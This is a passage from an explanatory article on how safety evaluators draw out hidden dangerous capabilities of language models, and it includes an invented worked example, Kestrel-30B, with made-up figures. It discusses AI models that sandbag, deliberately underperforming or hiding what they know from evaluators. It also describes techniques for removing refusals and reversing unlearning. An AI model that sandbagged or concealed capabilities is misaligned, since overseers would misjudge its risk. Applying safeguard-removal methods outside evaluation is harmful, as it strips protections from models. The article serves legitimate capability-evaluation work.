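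Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining what is wrong with a program. Both did worse in mathematics. The locked models imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, so they seldom produced a correct solution for the training to reward. With a model locked to produce random text, the training failed completely because it had no correct answers to reward.

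The arithmetic of expert iteration shows how sharply this matters. If the locked model solves 10% of problems, a round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it yields about six, and the other 58 examples are wrong answers picked at random. At 0.1%, more than half of all rounds yield no correct answer at all, because

0.999^640 ≈ 0.53

A deliberate sandbagger could be in this position even if it knows every answer. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was favourable, because they had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one's answers, which gave the training some good answers to build on. A real sandbagger might never produce one.

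When the researchers combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations of intermediate quality, the models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with rewards alone. An evaluator without a virologist might get such demonstrations from a biology student or an older model, but they would come from the target domain.

On multiple-choice tests, a model that guesses gets plenty of rewards, but each one reveals the answer to a question, so the evaluator has to test the model on unrelated facts. A model is less likely to guess a written answer correctly, so guessing reveals less, but written answers are harder to grade. Running the code grades programming answers automatically, while a laboratory protocol needs an expert or a reliable answer key, so this kind of training is cheap only in some domains.

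An evaluator can also reward correct answers on harmless subjects, which would keep the method domain-agnostic. But if the model already does its best on those subjects, this has the same weakness as fine-tuning on them.

### Training on the domain itself

Wallace and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at cyberattacks, in addition to a version trained only not to refuse.

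The biology version was trained with a web browser on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. The public data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of this version. The mixture also included the anti-refusal data. Comparing the biology version with the anti-refusal version therefore shows the combined effect of the biology data and the browsing training.

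The researchers attribute most of the biology version's improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser, which is encouraging for an evaluator who has no biology data. But a browser can supply facts the model never learned, as the French–English dictionary does in the translation example. Evaluators should report scores with and without tools, because the difference between them doesn't measure what is stored in the weights.

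The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training on that task. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other in-house biology tests. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss did badly because OpenAI had cut several of its biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining. They gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. The two models had similar general ability and scored about the same on biology, so the cut had no obvious effect. The comparison is a good use of a control model, because anti-refusal training alone couldn't have answered the question.

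Domain training helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, in which it could use a terminal and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. On simulated company networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

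They also fine-tuned gpt-oss on another model's successful attempts, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither improved the score by more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. A few hundred hacking exercises seem unlikely to fix these. An evaluator whose model fails for these reasons may learn more by giving it better software tools than by adding hacking data.

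According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues warn that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that further pretraining on biology might have made the model more capable. The study therefore estimates what a skilled attacker could do with this model but doesn't set an upper limit.

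### What developers do now

Developers usually publish evaluation results in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is unusually specific about which version took which biology test.

Anthropic found that refusals could lower scores in expert red teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model), in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests about known biological weapons. Several of these scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic used the final model for automated tests about novel weapons. Refusals are probably less of a problem there because the tests involve predicting and designing biological sequences, which looks like ordinary research.

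The company treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Some of that evidence comes from the helpful-only version, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic writes that the model's poor calibration, such as its tendency to overstate how well a design will work, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, and it may well be right, but comparing the two versions on the same harmless research task would be more convincing.

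The card is also inconsistent about which version of Mythos 5.1 was tested. Its summary attributes all the evaluations to the final version, but the biology section attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only version. The description of the biology tests covers model versions, tools and graders but mentions no fine-tuning on biology, so a reader can't tell how much such training would have added.

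Anthropic has since released a newer model. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos access isn't equivalent to having a helpful-only model, since Anthropic needed a separate version to avoid refusals in Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's decision that the new model doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. Without that number, nobody can judge whether better elicitation might have changed the decision.

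Helpful-only models are also useful outside biology. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The ordinary model's refusal revealed little about its ability, but the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed.

OpenAI gave an outside tester, the nonprofit SecureBio, both the version of a model it planned to launch and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

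| Model | Test | Version tested | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology and cyberattack | Anti-refusal and domain-trained | Below High |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known biological weapons | Partly an earlier helpful-only version | Treated as capable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel biological weapons, automated tests | Final version | Threshold not crossed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only and ordinary | Helpful-only version well below the level needed |
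| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio's biology tests | Launch candidate and helpful-only | Treated as High in biology |

Elicitation matters less once a developer has decided that a model is dangerous. Using automated benchmarks and the work of experts, OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. If a model crosses a threshold without special training, better elicitation could only show that it is even more capable. But when a developer concludes that a model is below the threshold, readers need to know how hard the developer tried to bring out the capability.

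Developers also have to allow for models that hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A helpful-only model doesn't remove that concern, because it can still sandbag.

### A report for an invented model

Kestrel-30B is an invented open-weight chat model. Its developer says it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used unlearning on biology papers. An outside evaluator wants to measure the model's virology knowledge but has no virology examples to train it on.

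The evaluator uses 800 multiple-choice questions that other models can't answer from the options alone, and 100 questions that need written answers. Two virologists grade the written answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. For the anti-refusal training, the evaluator uses 3,000 compliant replies about fraud, burglary and malware. The ordinary text is 400 encyclopedia passages about history, geography and engineering. The evaluator searches for biology terms, then checks by hand, and removes anything close to the target domain.

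The evaluator first chooses the training settings using control models, so the results for Kestrel aren't the best of many attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Kestrel-30B | Multiple choice | Written answers | Refusals, written test | General knowledge | Long harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 2 | 91 | 74 | 60 |
| Refusal direction removed | 32 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 56 |
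| Anti-refusal training | 32 | 12 | 3 | 73 | 54 |
| Anti-refusal training, then ordinary text | 51 | 29 | 4 | 72 | 53 |

Anti-refusal training nearly eliminated refusals, but the model still answered few written questions correctly and its multiple-choice score hardly changed, so something other than refusal was keeping the score low. Training on 400 passages of ordinary text, none of them about virology, then raised the multiple-choice score by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This increase represents about 150 more correct answers.

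The evaluator also fine-tuned four smaller control models on the same ordinary text and gave them the multiple-choice test.

| Control model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the biology | 26 | 27 |
| Knows the biology and shows it | 44 | 45 |
| Knows the biology, hidden by circuit-breaking | 27 | 41 |
| Password-locked on virology only | 30 | 30 |

The first two controls gained only one point each, so practice with the test can't explain Kestrel's rise. The training unlocked the model with circuit-breaking but not the one locked on virology alone. These results support a conclusion like this:

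> Kestrel-30B has virology knowledge that it does not show when asked normally. After anti-refusal training and fine-tuning on text without biology, it answered 51% of multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 31%, and 29% of written questions, up from 2%. Refusals hid part of this knowledge, and unlearning probably hid more. The model may know more than these scores show, because this training lowered its score on a long harmless task by 7 points and failed on a control model locked on virology alone. The tests did not measure whether the model could guide someone through laboratory work.

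The report doesn't give a recovery fraction, because Kestrel's full score is unknown. It should include the training settings, the number of runs and a sample of the written answers, so that others can repeat the work.

An overclaimed version might read:

> With its safeguards removed, Kestrel-30B reached its true virology score of 51%. Virologists score 62%, so the model poses no serious risk. It showed no sign of sandbagging.

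The same data don't support any of this. The treatment ended most refusals, but nobody knows how much of the unlearning it reversed, so 51% is only the highest score the evaluator obtained. The comparison with virologists relies on the assumptions that the model can't score higher and that someone who knows less than a virologist can't do serious harm. The last sentence is technically true, but the method found no sign of sandbagging in the model locked on virology either.

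It would be just as wrong to write that Kestrel can help people make biological weapons. The model answered 29% of the written questions correctly, which shows that it has some knowledge but not that it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

If training on ordinary text had left the multiple-choice score at 32%, the evaluator could fairly have concluded that no method raised the score, and that the same methods worked on a model with circuit-breaking but not on one locked on virology alone. The evaluator should not have reported that Kestrel lacks virology knowledge.

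The evaluator's next step depends on the threshold in the developer's policy. If the policy requires stronger safeguards at 50% on the multiple-choice test, a score of 51% is enough to justify them, since the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower. If the threshold is 62%, a score of 51% doesn't settle whether the model can reach it, and the evaluator should ask the developer for the model from before unlearning or find a virologist who can write a few demonstrations.
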